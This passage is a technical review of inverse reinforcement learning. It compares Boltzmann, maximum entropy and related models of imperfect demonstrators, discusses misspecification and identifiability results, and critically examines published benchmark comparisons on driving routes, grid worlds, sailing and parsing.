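The Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models differ in whether possible later mistakes affect earlier choices. Suppose one fork leads to streets worth 1 and 0.9, and another to streets worth 1 and −100. A Boltzmann driver values both forks at 1, as if no mistake could happen after either. A maximum causal entropy driver values the first at log(e¹ + e⁰·⁹), or 1.64, and the second at 1, so prefers the first, where a wrong turn does little harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse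 Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives this as a reason to use the causal entropy model for people, since someone with limited abilities may avoid plans that are sensitive to mistakes.

A learner can either follow a fitted maximum entropy model's random policy or plan for the fitted reward, which removes the randomness. The guarantee of equal return covers only the random policy. Planning helps if the model has correctly identified the mistakes, as it does with the 10–8 split. With the 6–12 split, the fitted w is negative, so the planner sends every trip through the industrial estate and the learner earns −1, while the driver earned −0.3.

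Someone also has to choose β. Ramachandran and Amir describe it as the learner's degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. If every reward is free to scale, a wrong β only rescales the result. It matters more when the learner already knows part of the reward. Suppose the riverside street has a toll of 1 and is otherwise worth an unknown amount x, the industrial street is worth 0, and the driver pays the toll on 73% of trips. The model then requires β(x − 1) = 1, so

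x = 1 + 1/β

A learner that assumes β = 1 infers x = 2, and one that assumes β = 5 infers x = 1.2. Both rank the riverside street as better today, but their rankings would differ if the toll rose to 1.5.

A single β can also be wrong because people take more care over some decisions than others. A driver with w = 1, β = 2.20 at the junction and β = 0.11 at the fork would produce exactly the proportions in the 20 trips. The one-weight Boltzmann model fits them badly because it forces β to be the same in both places. But allowing two values doesn't settle which street the driver likes. Even if both values were known, the trips would be only 1.6 times as probable under w = 1 as under w = −1, because careless choices provide little evidence about preferences.

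### When the errors are systematic

Random Boltzmann errors never lead a demonstrator to choose the worse action more often than the better one. A bias can make the worse action more common, in which case more data makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer.

A short horizon is a simple example. Suppose a driver can have a reward worth 1 now or one worth 10 after five steps, and would on reflection use a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The delayed reward is better, because its discounted value is 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.9. But the driver acts as though the discount factor were 0.5, which reduces that value to 0.31, and so always takes the immediate reward. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour with a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the delayed reward is worth at most 1.7 before discounting, rather than 10.

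In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two imperfect demonstrators. One was a Q-learning program, which learns action values by trial and error. They stopped it before it reached the optimal policy. The other maximised its reward over only the next k steps. In both cases, their method's reward estimates were substantially closer to the true reward than those of Ng and Russell's 2000 algorithm, and its policies lost less reward.

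The test was mild, however, because the Q-learner had come reasonably close to the optimal policy and k was only slightly below the full horizon. The rival algorithm assumes optimal behaviour, so beating it doesn't show that the Boltzmann model suits a short-sighted demonstrator. Showing that would require a comparison with a learner that models the short horizon.

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated demonstrators with several kinds of irrationality, in random MDPs and a driving task, and gave the learner either the correct model of the demonstrator or a Boltzmann model with β = 10. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between the kinds of irrationality. In one grid world, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is beyond its horizon, and the Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward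 can't be much larger than the nearby one.

A demonstrator's irrationality sometimes helps a learner that models it correctly. Under the Boltzmann model, for example, an imperfect driver's error rate reveals how much better one street is than another, while a perfect driver's choices reveal only which street is better.

### How wrong can the model be?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. They assume the learner has unlimited data and so knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. The learner returns a reward that would produce this policy under its model of the demonstrator. They then ask whether this reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, or at least has the same optimal policies.

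| Assumed model | Same ranking of all policies | Same optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Not guaranteed even if the model is right | Only if the model is exactly right |
| Boltzmann | If only β is wrong | If the demonstrator takes the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | If only the weight on entropy is wrong | In some further cases, with no simple description |

A Boltzmann learner can identify the best choices and still misjudge how much they matter. Suppose a driver faces two separate forks and chooses wrongly 10% of the time at each, regardless of the stakes. The right choice earns 10 more reward than the wrong one at the first fork, and 0.1 more at the second. The learner infers a difference of log 9, or about 2.20, at both. It therefore treats a mistake at either fork as equally bad, although a mistake at the first loses 100 times as much reward.

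The Boltzmann and maximum entropy models are not interchangeable either. Suppose the straight road in the junction example is worth 0.2 and both streets are worth 0. A maximum entropy driver turns off on 62% of trips because two routes lie that way. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model and fits a separate reward to each action infers that turning off is better by 0.49, when going straight is actually better by 0.2.

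Skalse and Abate's most worrying result is that none of the three models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities differ from those the demonstrator acts on. This covers many demonstrators who plan over short horizons or hold false beliefs about their environment. The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that every such error does harm. Such a guarantee also requires exactly the same optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate expect small errors to lead to similar, though not identical, policies.

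*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) measures distances instead. Let θ\* be the true reward parameters and θ̃ those the learner infers. The paper measures the assumed model's error by the KL divergence, which is the extra log-loss from predicting the demonstrator with that model instead of the true action probabilities.

Their first result is that, in any problem with continuous actions and for any recorded data, a demonstrator can behave arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still have a true reward far from the inferred one. The squared error exceeds half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. The proof constructs a demonstrator who favours tiny intervals around exactly the recorded actions, but only under the true reward. Real biases are unlikely to match the data set in this way.

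Their second result is a bound. If the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in θ, with curvature at least c, then on average

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × KL

With unlimited data the proof is short. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-loss of the assumed model at θ. It equals the KL divergence at θ plus a constant, and θ̃ minimises it. Strong concavity of the log-probabilities gives

(c/2)‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ ℓ(θ\*) − ℓ(θ̃) = KL(θ\*) − KL(θ̃) ≤ KL(θ\*)

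The last step holds because a KL divergence is never negative. The bound is linear in the squared error, so reducing the model's divergence to a quarter halves the bound on the distance between the rewards.

The concavity condition excludes many of the cases this comparison covers. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample in which the value of moving up is max(θ, 10 − θ), so moving up is the best action for low and high θ but not in between. The value of turning off in the junction example, |w|, has the same V shape. Turning off breaks the condition under the maximum entropy model too.

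For particular biases, they also bound the divergence itself. If the demonstrator acts on a discount factor γ\* and the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × R_max × |γ̃ − γ\*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ\*))

With two actions, rewards up to 1, γ̃ = 0.9 and γ\* = 0.8, the bound is 20. A model that chooses between two actions with equal probability never has a divergence above log 2, or 0.69, so the bound is too loose to be of much use here. But it falls to zero as the discount factors approach each other, so the error does too.

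The experiments are more encouraging. In three grid worlds, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from demonstrators who underestimated the risk of accidental moves or discounted too heavily. Small errors in its model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-optimal play inferred the wrong landing spot, but its error shrank as the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behaviour into its model. However, each task had only one unknown number, and a model improved through a better theory of human error, rather than by mixing in the actual behaviour, might approach the truth less smoothly.

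### Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from error

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner can't infer both the demonstrator's errors and the reward from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner observes only the policy π = p(R).

Any reward, even a reward of zero, is compatible with the observed policy π under some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. A planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward fits a reward of 1 for each observed action and 0 for the rest. A planner that seeks the lowest reward fits the same reward with its signs reversed. In the junction example, a driver with w = 1 who maximises reward behaves exactly like a driver with w = −1 who minimises it. They would also behave alike in other cities,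 so watching them there wouldn't tell them apart.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the degenerate pairs above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest program that describes it. From any sensible pair, a short program can compute the policy, and another can turn the policy into one of the degenerate pairs. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the sensible one, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human biases is much more complex than they are. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer w = 1 to w = −1.

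Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result is false in some contrived languages. They assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no settled definition.

Not knowing the reward can lead to large regret, which is the shortfall from the best return. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that any policy has, under some reward, at least half the largest possible regret. If w can be anything from −1 to 1 in the junction example, the largest regret is 2. A learner with no information about w can do no better than an average feature of 0, which risks a regret of 1.

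Apprenticeship learning partly avoids the problem, because its guarantee holds for any w. The learner has to separate the reward from the driver's errors only if it aims to outperform the driver. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this separation requires "normative assumptions", which can't come from observation. Syed and Schapire's assumption about the signs of w's components is one example, and the Boltzmann model's requirement that β be positive is another.

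Most replies to the argument restrict the set of planners instead of disputing it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Evans and colleagues infer particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, together with preferences. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and co-authors tried in 2019 to learn general biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues' own bound also applies only when the learner starts with a nearly correct planner. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that such assumptions about the planner could come from people's judgments of when someone else is being irrational, since people often agree on these.

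### Learning from ranked demonstrators

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts* (Castro, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses one kind of extra information, a ranking of the demonstrators by skill. The learner looks for weights that give each rank a higher return than the rank below it, with the largest possible margins. This is a convex quadratic program, and slack variables allow for some errors in the ranking.

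Castro and colleagues prove that even a perfect demonstrator can leave important parts of the reward unknown. If a driver always takes the riverside street, the learner can infer that this route is best, but not whether the industrial street is slightly worse than the straight road or disastrous. A ranked demonstrator who uses the industrial street supplies that information. Rankings can also settle the sign of w. If someone ranks a riverside trip above an industrial one, w must be positive, while the 20 unranked trips are only weak evidence of this.

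Castro and colleagues tested their learner on a 16 by 16 grid where even rows were better than odd rows, a difference the optimal route didn't reveal. With four ranks of demonstrator, their learner consistently did at least 20% better than apprenticeship learning, and they report similar results against maximum margin planning. The comparison is uneven because the rival methods were given only the expert's demonstrations. In a preface, Castro says that the paper was rejected in 2011 and posted almost unchanged, and that it is not one to "send out for review in its current form".

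The rankings may come from a simple measure of success. Castro and colleagues ranked taxi drivers in Hangzhou by the share of the day each driver spent without a passenger. This assumes that the measure captures what the drivers want. The measure would mislead a learner about a driver who likes long breaks.

### Starting from a belief about the reward

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, don't require the demonstrator to be optimal. Their learner starts with a rough guess at the costs and seeks a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator under a cost function close to that guess. They formulate this as a convex–concave game between the policy and the costs, and prove convergence bounds for it. Without the term that rewards closeness to the guess, the method reduces to apprenticeship learning.

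A small version of the game shows what the guess does. Suppose the learner in the junction example guesses w = 1. It chooses an average feature m, while an opponent chooses w between −1 and 1 to minimise

w(m − 0.1) + α(w − 1)²

where α is the learner's trust in the guess. At α = 0, the learner copies the driver with m = 0.1. For α up to 0.45, the solution is m = 0.1 + 2α, and above that the learner always takes the riverside street. Increasing α therefore moves the learner gradually from copying to correcting. If the guess is w = −1, the same change moves it towards the industrial street, reaching it every time at α = 0.55. The method gives the learner a way to use a belief, but the demonstrations can't show whether the belief is right.

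### Declaring how bad the demonstrator may be

The method of Kim and colleagues (2026) instead takes as input an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's sub-optimality gap. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each limit adds linear constraints, so the remaining rewards form a convex set. Adding demonstrators can shrink this set but cannot enlarge it.

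The limit can help the learner identify the preference even when the demonstrator is poor. Suppose the learner in the junction example knows that w is either 1 or −1. The driver's average feature is 0.1, so the gap is 0.9 if w = 1 and 1.1 if w = −1. A declared limit of 1 rules out w = −1, which leaves w = 1. But a limit of 1.2 rules out neither value, and a limit of 0.8 rules out both.

Kim and colleagues prove two general guarantees. The first is that if some average of the demonstrators is close to optimal and the declared limits on their sub-optimality are small, the truly optimal policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward. The second does not need a near-optimal demonstrator. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's gap from optimal under that reward exceeds the declared limit, and that this limit is nearly equal to the same demonstrator's actual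 gap under some correct reward.

They also construct cases in which maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error while their own bound becomes arbitrarily small. Their grid-world experiment shows how this can happen. The grid has 20 portals that serve as shortcuts, and each demonstrator knows only one of them. Nearly everyone walks past any given portal, which the maximum entropy learner takes as evidence that using it isn't worthwhile. The demonstrators' ignorance is a bias, and the model has no place for it. Kim and colleagues scored each learned reward by how sub-optimal it makes the truly optimal policy appear, so lower is better:

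| | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When the demonstrators instead became more skilled, with the last one knowing every portal, maximum entropy improved from 0.594 to 0.330 and the feasible-set method improved from 0.428 to 0.002.

They repeated the test with a language model and five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned score should rank a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one, and a score that didn't distinguish them would succeed half the time. The feasible-set method ranked the correct answer higher in 70% of comparisons on average, and maximum entropy did so in 32%. Maximum entropy did worse than chance because it rewarded what the demonstrators did often, and most of their tool calls were wrong.

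In practice, the right limits may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data. That check requires a measure of performance that doesn't come from the demonstrations.

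## What happened when the methods were run side by side?

If convexity matters in practice, methods that solve a convex problem should do better than non-convex methods when both learn from the same demonstrations. Researchers published several such comparisons between 2007 and 2023. The convex methods they tested were apprenticeship learning, its game-theoretic version, maximum margin planning and maximum entropy. The non-convex methods fit the Boltzmann Q-value model by policy matching, maximum likelihood or MAP estimation.

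### Predicting drivers' routes

For their 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They dropped trips that were too short, too cyclic or too noisy, trained each model on a fifth of the rest (about 1,850 trips) and tested it on the other 7,403. Each model predicted a trip's route from its start and destination. The reward was linear in 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns.

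| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, no learning | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann, highest-reward route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy performed best on every measure, and its lead was statistically significant at the 1% level. Maximum margin planning, which also solves a convex optimization problem, performed worst of the learned models. The Boltzmann model, which is non-convex, ranked between them.

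The two Boltzmann rows use the same learned weights. Choosing the route with the highest reward under those weights, instead of the most probable route, removes the effect of label bias on the prediction and increases the matched distance by 0.44 percentage points. Under maximum entropy the most probable route is also the one with the highest reward, so the remaining gap of 1.05 points between the methods must come from the weights. The Boltzmann weights may be worse because the model describes drivers less well, or because learning stopped at a local maximum. Runs from other starting weights could have distinguished these explanations, but Ziebart and colleagues report none.

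Converted from log-probabilities, a typical route had a probability of about 1 in 940 under maximum entropy and about 1 in 2,700 under the Boltzmann model. This comparison may favor maximum entropy, which Ziebart and colleagues trained on a limited class of reasonably good paths. If they also computed its probabilities within that class, the total probability was spread over fewer routes.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) reports a much larger test of the same three models, on 360,000 validation trips from nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Manchester. A prediction counts as correct only if the highest-reward route matches the driver's exactly. The linear and neural-network learners started within about 2% of hand-tuned costs, which combine travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The "segment weights"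 column shows results for a reward that gives every road segment its own weight.

| Method | Driving, linear reward | Driving, segment weights | Driving, neural network | Two-wheelers, linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned costs | 42.74% | – | – | 44.75% |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.44% | 48.53% | 42.41% | 46.87% |
| Boltzmann (MAP) | 45.24% | 49.00% | 46.17% | 49.33% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.21% | 49.22% | 45.44% | 49.14% |

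With a linear reward, the Boltzmann model and maximum entropy differ by 0.03 points on driving, or about 108 trips in 360,000, which is well within sampling error. Maximum entropy no longer has the lead it had in Pittsburgh. With a neural network, where neither problem is convex, the Boltzmann model leads by 0.73 points, about six standard errors. The good starting point helps the Boltzmann model, because a learner that starts near sensible costs is less likely to settle on a poor local maximum. The result shows that local maxima need not be a problem given a good first guess, but it doesn't show what would happen without one.

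Maximum margin planning scored 0.30 points below the hand-tuned driving costs it started from. The Google researchers say the method is not robust to real-world noise. The junction example shows how noise can harm the method. The convex objective there is lowest at w = 0, although a positive w would predict more trips correctly.

The choice of reward affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. Segment weights raised the accuracy of maximum margin planning by 6.1 points, more than twice the original gap between it and the other two methods. They also reduced that gap to 0.7 points or less. A reward with segment weights is still linear, so this gain did not require giving up convexity.

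Maximum entropy was also the hardest of the three to train. Its loss jumped sharply when rewards approached zero, because the sum over paths becomes infinite if the penalty for going round in circles is too small. The researchers kept training under control by carefully choosing the initial weights, learning rates and stopping conditions. They point out that the Boltzmann model and maximum margin planning cannot fail this way.

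The study's own method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, combines maximum entropy, the Boltzmann model and maximum margin planning. It considers all paths for the first H steps, as maximum entropy does, and then assumes the driver takes the best route. Apart from the margin, H = 0 gives maximum margin planning, H = 1 gives the Boltzmann model, and an unlimited H gives maximum entropy. H = 10 produced the best routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. But assuming the best route after H steps brings back the convex term that breaks the proof of concavity for the Boltzmann model, so the most accurate method in this study has no general guarantee against local maxima. Its lead was also small. With the largest reward model, it beat the next-best method by 0.23 points on driving (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points on two-wheelers (p = 0.122), neither of which is significant at the usual 5%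 level.

### Grid worlds with few demonstrations

Most other comparisons use a grid world, a simulated board on which the demonstrator moves from square to square. The experimenter chooses the true reward and can therefore measure how much of it a learned policy earns.

In 2007, Neu and Szepesvári compared the max-margin version of apprenticeship learning with three ways of minimising the policy-matching objective: plain gradients, natural gradients and RPROP, which adapts the size of each step. Their 10 by 10 grid had five features, and moves succeeded 70% of the time. The learner saw ten runs of 100 steps by an optimal demonstrator. They tested the original features, linear transformations of them, and features with added random noise of up to half their maximum value. The table shows the mean squared error in the action probabilities, with the standard deviation in brackets.

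| Method | Original features | Transformed features | Perturbed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy matching, plain gradient | 0.0011 (0.0068) | 0.0256 (0.0237) | 0.1377 (0.3428) |
| Policy matching, natural gradient | 0.0051 (0.0010) | 0 (0) | 0.0163 (0.0165) |
| Policy matching, RPROP | 0.0130 (0.0134) | 0.0110 (0.0076) | 0.0197 (0.0179) |
| Apprenticeship learning | 0.0473 (0.1476) | 0.0702 (0.0228) | 0.2473 (0.3007) |

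Apprenticeship learning, the only convex method here, has the largest error in every column, even though Neu and Szepesvári used the best policy it found in 100 iterations. But the error measure is essentially what policy matching minimises, and apprenticeship learning is not designed to minimise it.

The column for perturbed features is the most informative about local minima. The plain gradient's error has a standard deviation 2.5 times its mean, which suggests that a few runs went very badly and the rest went well. The bad runs could have been stuck in poor local minima, or they could have been progressing slowly when Neu and Szepesvári stopped them after 100 iterations. The natural gradient has the same local minima, but its error is about an eighth as large, so the search method can matter a great deal even when the objective stays the same.

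Another test used a sailing problem, in which a boat has to cross a small lake quickly while the wind changes at random. Error here was measured as the share of positions in which the learned policy chose a different action from the optimal one, and the natural gradient again did clearly better than apprenticeship learning.

Choi and Kim ran a broader comparison in 2011, on grids of 24 by 24 and 32 by 32 squares. They divided each grid into square regions and gave every region its own weight, so the learner had to find between 36 and 1,024 weights. Each training set had ten runs of 50 steps, or 500 decisions in all. The table shows how far the learned policy's return fell below the demonstrator's, averaged over ten training sets. For the last two rows, they also gave the learner the bell-shaped distribution from which they had drawn the true weights.

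| Return lost | 24 × 24, 36 weights | 24 × 24, 144 weights | 24 × 24, 576 weights | 32 × 32, 64 weights | 32 × 32, 256 weights | 32 × 32, 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 10.74 | 16.32 | 13.72 | 13.58 | 10.59 | 8.87 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 2.22 | 2.91 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.28 | 1.91 |
| Policy matching, natural gradient | 2.49 | 8.97 | 8.74 | 1.08 | 12.84 | 10.97 |
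| Bayesian sampling | 2.21 | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | 0.90 | – |
| Boltzmann (MAP) | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

Maximum margin planning lost the most in four of the six settings, and policy matching with natural gradients lost the most in the other two. Policy matching with plain gradients did better than maximum entropy in five of the six, although its optimization problem is not convex. Policy matching lost between 3 and 17 times as much with natural gradients as with plain gradients on the same objective. Neu and Szepesvári found the reverse with noisy features. Choi and Kim suggest that the correction used by natural gradients works poorly when there are many weights.

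They attribute the poor result of maximum margin planning to the small training sets. But maximum margin planning is among the best methods on their second measure, the distance between the learned and true weights, which seems to contradict that explanation. The last row of the next table adds a learner that ignores the data and sets every weight to zero. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, its expected error is about 0.1 times the square root of the number of weights.

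| Error in the weights | 36 weights | 144 weights | 576 weights | 64 weights | 256 weights | 1,024 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 | 1.26 | 2.38 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 3.17 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 11.98 | 22.11 | 7.91 | 15.48 | 25.52 |
| Policy matching, plain gradient | 3.77 | 6.63 | 16.60 | 5.21 | 9.05 | 17.36 |
| Policy matching, natural gradient | 3.04 | 6.84 | 16.83 | 3.50 | 8.88 | 21.25 |
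| Bayesian sampling | 0.86 | 1.36 | – | 0.98 | 1.71 | – |
| Boltzmann (MAP) | 0.83 | 1.30 | 2.40 | 0.94 | 1.62 | 3.17 |
| All weights zero | 0.60 | 1.20 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 3.20 |

If the true weights had a standard deviation of 0.1, maximum margin planning's error in the weights is almost exactly what a learner would get by guessing zero for all of them. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance, and guessing zero would then give errors from 1.9 to 10.1. Maximum margin planning would have removed about two thirds of that error in five of the six settings, even when it had 1,024 weights to learn from 500 decisions. It is more likely that 0.1 was the standard deviation and that the learned weights were close to zero. If so, the low error is little evidence of learning, and maximum margin planning failed here much as it does in the junction example.

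A large error in the weights is also a poor guide to how well the policy performs. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes this error much larger but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so maximum entropy can have the largest errors in the weights and still lose little return.

Choi and Kim say that MAP estimation was consistently better than Bayesian sampling on both measures. This is true in the tables above, where both methods used the distribution of the true weights as their prior. With a uniform prior, MAP had the larger error in the weights in all four settings where they ran both, and in the 64-weight problem it lost 1.63 of the return, compared with 0.35 for sampling. MAP did better in a car-racing problem with 3,150 states. The demonstrator took 20.4 steps on average to reach the goal, the policy learned by MAP took 24.8, and the one learned from the posterior mean took 33.0.

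Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also used a grid world in 2011, with 16 weights and runs of up to 60 steps. They compared seven methods, including maximum entropy, policy matching, the projection version of apprenticeship learning and the two game versions of Syed and colleagues. Their own method, maximum likelihood with smoothed Boltzmann values, earned the most reward when it learned from at least 30 runs. Maximum entropy did worse, and they suggest that it needs longer demonstrations. In a second test, on a simulated highway, a person drove in four styles, and the learner had to sort the drives by style and learn a reward for each style. The demonstrations were longer in this test, and maximum entropy and maximum likelihood were the two most effective methods.

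These tests may have favoured maximum likelihood. When a method returned only a reward, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used a Boltzmann policy to turn it into behaviour. Maximum likelihood chooses its weights for that kind of policy, but the other methods may return weights on a scale that makes the policy too random or too deterministic.

### When a few wrong moves are expensive

In 2012, Ratia and colleagues argued that a grid world with random rewards is too easy, because a learner can do well just by finding the best square. They built two harder grid worlds. In one, the demonstrator has to follow a narrow passage beside a pit to reach a corner. In the other, squares off a few marked paths earn nothing. They compared maximum likelihood, policy matching and the game version of apprenticeship learning.

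In the narrow passage, all three methods earned more than 0.95, compared with the demonstrator's 0.996. Maximum likelihood earned 0.987. On the marked paths, all three came very close to the demonstrator's 0.936. Ratia and colleagues attribute the shortfalls in the narrow passage mainly to solutions stuck in local minima, which sent the learner into the pit or made it slow to climb out.

The differences were much larger on the sailing problem, where each learner was given 5,120 demonstrated trips. The time estimates in brackets are for the exact gradient and for an approximation that looks only one step ahead.

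| Method | Return | Return, one-step approximation | Same action as the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −11.76 | – | 100% |
| Maximum likelihood (332 s, 35 s) | −11.76 | −11.76 | 93.9% |
| Policy matching (376 s, 37 s) | −1,630 | −416 | 90.9% |
| Game version (523 s, 35 s) | −15,440 | −16,814 | 83.9% |

The true reward includes a penalty of 100,000 for sailing straight into the wind and between 1 and 4 for any other move. A few moves into the wind caused most of the lost return, so a difference of three percentage points in matching actions led to a difference of more than 1,600 in return. Maximum likelihood made none of these moves, although it also differed from the demonstrator in 6% of positions.

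In this comparison, a non-convex method matched the demonstrator and a convex one, the game version, did worst. But the game version's guarantee covers the mixture of all the policies it finds, and Ratia and colleagues tested a single policy that was optimal for the final weights. Those weights need not be a good reward, even when the mixture matches the demonstrator well. A local minimum is an unlikely cause of the game version's failures, because the game has none.

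Policy matching has local minima, and its returns varied more between runs than those of maximum likelihood, which uses the same model of the demonstrator. This is the most direct evidence in these comparisons that learners got stuck in local minima, but it is not proof, because a policy can also earn a low return at the global minimum of its objective. Proof would require finding another solution with a lower value of the same objective.

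### Parsing sentences

Neu and Szepesvári ran the most computationally demanding of the early comparisons, using about 30,000 hours of processor time. They treated parsing (finding a sentence's grammatical structure) as a planning problem. Each action applies a grammar rule to part of the sentence, the reward is the rule's score, and the demonstrator is the linguist who drew the correct tree. The learner had to find 3,392 weights from *Wall Street Journal* sentences of up to 15 words.

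Maximum margin planning, maximum entropy and policy matching all did significantly better than the perceptron (a simpler relative of maximum margin planning) and the projection and game versions of apprenticeship learning. On the standard test set, policy matching made 26.5% fewer errors than an ordinary statistical parser, and maximum entropy made 20.7% fewer. When Neu and Szepesvári repeated the test on different divisions of the data, the difference between these two methods was no longer significant.

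Policy matching did as well as maximum entropy and better than the projection method, even though policy matching is generally non-convex and the other two are convex. Maximum entropy remained convex even though Neu and Szepesvári summed over only the n best trees for each sentence. The logarithm of that sum is the largest value that any choice of n trees can give, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

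Apprenticeship learning was again at a disadvantage. A parser has to return one tree for each sentence, so Neu and Szepesvári left out the final step of mixing several policies, which the guarantee of equal return depends on. Maximum margin planning did much better here than in Choi and Kim's grids. It had far more data, and each sentence had a single correct tree, so the demonstrations seldom contradicted one another. This fits Choi and Kim's explanation that their training sets were too small.

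### Too many features

A convex problem can also give poor results if the features are badly chosen. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. They compared apprenticeship learning and maximum margin planning with their own method, FIRL, which builds new features from those it is given. The table shows results for a demonstrator who drove lawfully. The feature distance measures how far the learned policy's feature expectations are from the demonstrator's.

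| Method | Wrong actions | Feature distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Apprenticeship learning | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random policy | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

Both convex methods produced policies that drove at less than half the demonstrator's speed. Apprenticeship learning was barely better than a random policy, even on feature distance, the quantity it is designed to reduce. Demonstrations from a second driver, who sped and drove dangerously except near police cars, led to almost the same ranking of methods and similar figures.

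Levine and colleagues also tested a boosted version of maximum margin planning, which adds new features as it learns. Starting with all the original features, it did no better than the linear version, with 27.2% wrong actions. When they started it with only one feature they knew to be relevant, wrong actions fell to 24.1% and the average speed rose to the demonstrator's 2.410. However, the videos show that the learned driver still sped in the right-hand lane, which the average speed did not reveal.

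### Did convexity predict the results?

In Choi and Kim's smallest problem, an effect of convexity would be hard to detect because methods of the same type gave such different results. The two convex methods lost 10.74 and 0.33 of the return, a factor of more than 30 apart. The two versions of policy matching, which share one non-convex objective and differ only in search method, lost 0.15 and 2.49, a factor of about 17 apart.

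The methods also differ in too many other ways for these experiments to isolate it. Maximum entropy and the Boltzmann model make different assumptions about how people choose routes, and maximum margin planning makes no assumption about how errors arise. Switching methods changes the model of the demonstrator, the objective and the search at once.

Authors' preferences may also have affected the results. In almost every comparison, the method that came first was one the authors had proposed or were recommending. Maximum entropy, maximum likelihood, FIRL and Receding Horizon Inverse Planning each came first in the paper that introduced it. This need not be unfair, since researchers publish methods that work on the problems they study, and they know best how to tune their own. Neu and Szepesvári, for example, set their learning rates by hand. But it makes a narrow win weak evidence, and such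 wins can arise easily, as in the parser study, where the apparent winner's lead disappeared under a stricter test.

The experiments provide even less evidence about how well the methods tolerate mistakes. The demonstrators in the grid worlds and on the lake were optimal or nearly so, so those tests couldn't show whether a learner copes with errors. The road studies used real drivers, but the Google researchers worked hard to remove noisy and sub-optimal routes from their data. Both road studies also scored predictions by how well they matched what the driver did. If a driver took a wrong turn, a learner that predicted the better route scored lower. This is a suitable way to measure how well a learner predicts behaviour, but it can't distinguish a learner that has inferred the driver's preferences from one that has copied the driver's mistakes.

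A simple, direct test for local maxima would run the same method on the same data from many starting weights and compare the final values of the objective. If the values differ, some runs stopped short of the best one. The published figures are mostly averages over different training sets, which mix the effect of the starting weights with the effect of the data. Using many starting weights is also a practical remedy, because choosing the run with the highest likelihood doesn't require the true reward. In the junction example, where half the starting weights between −1 and 1 lead to the wrong peak, five random starts would all fail only about 3% of the time.
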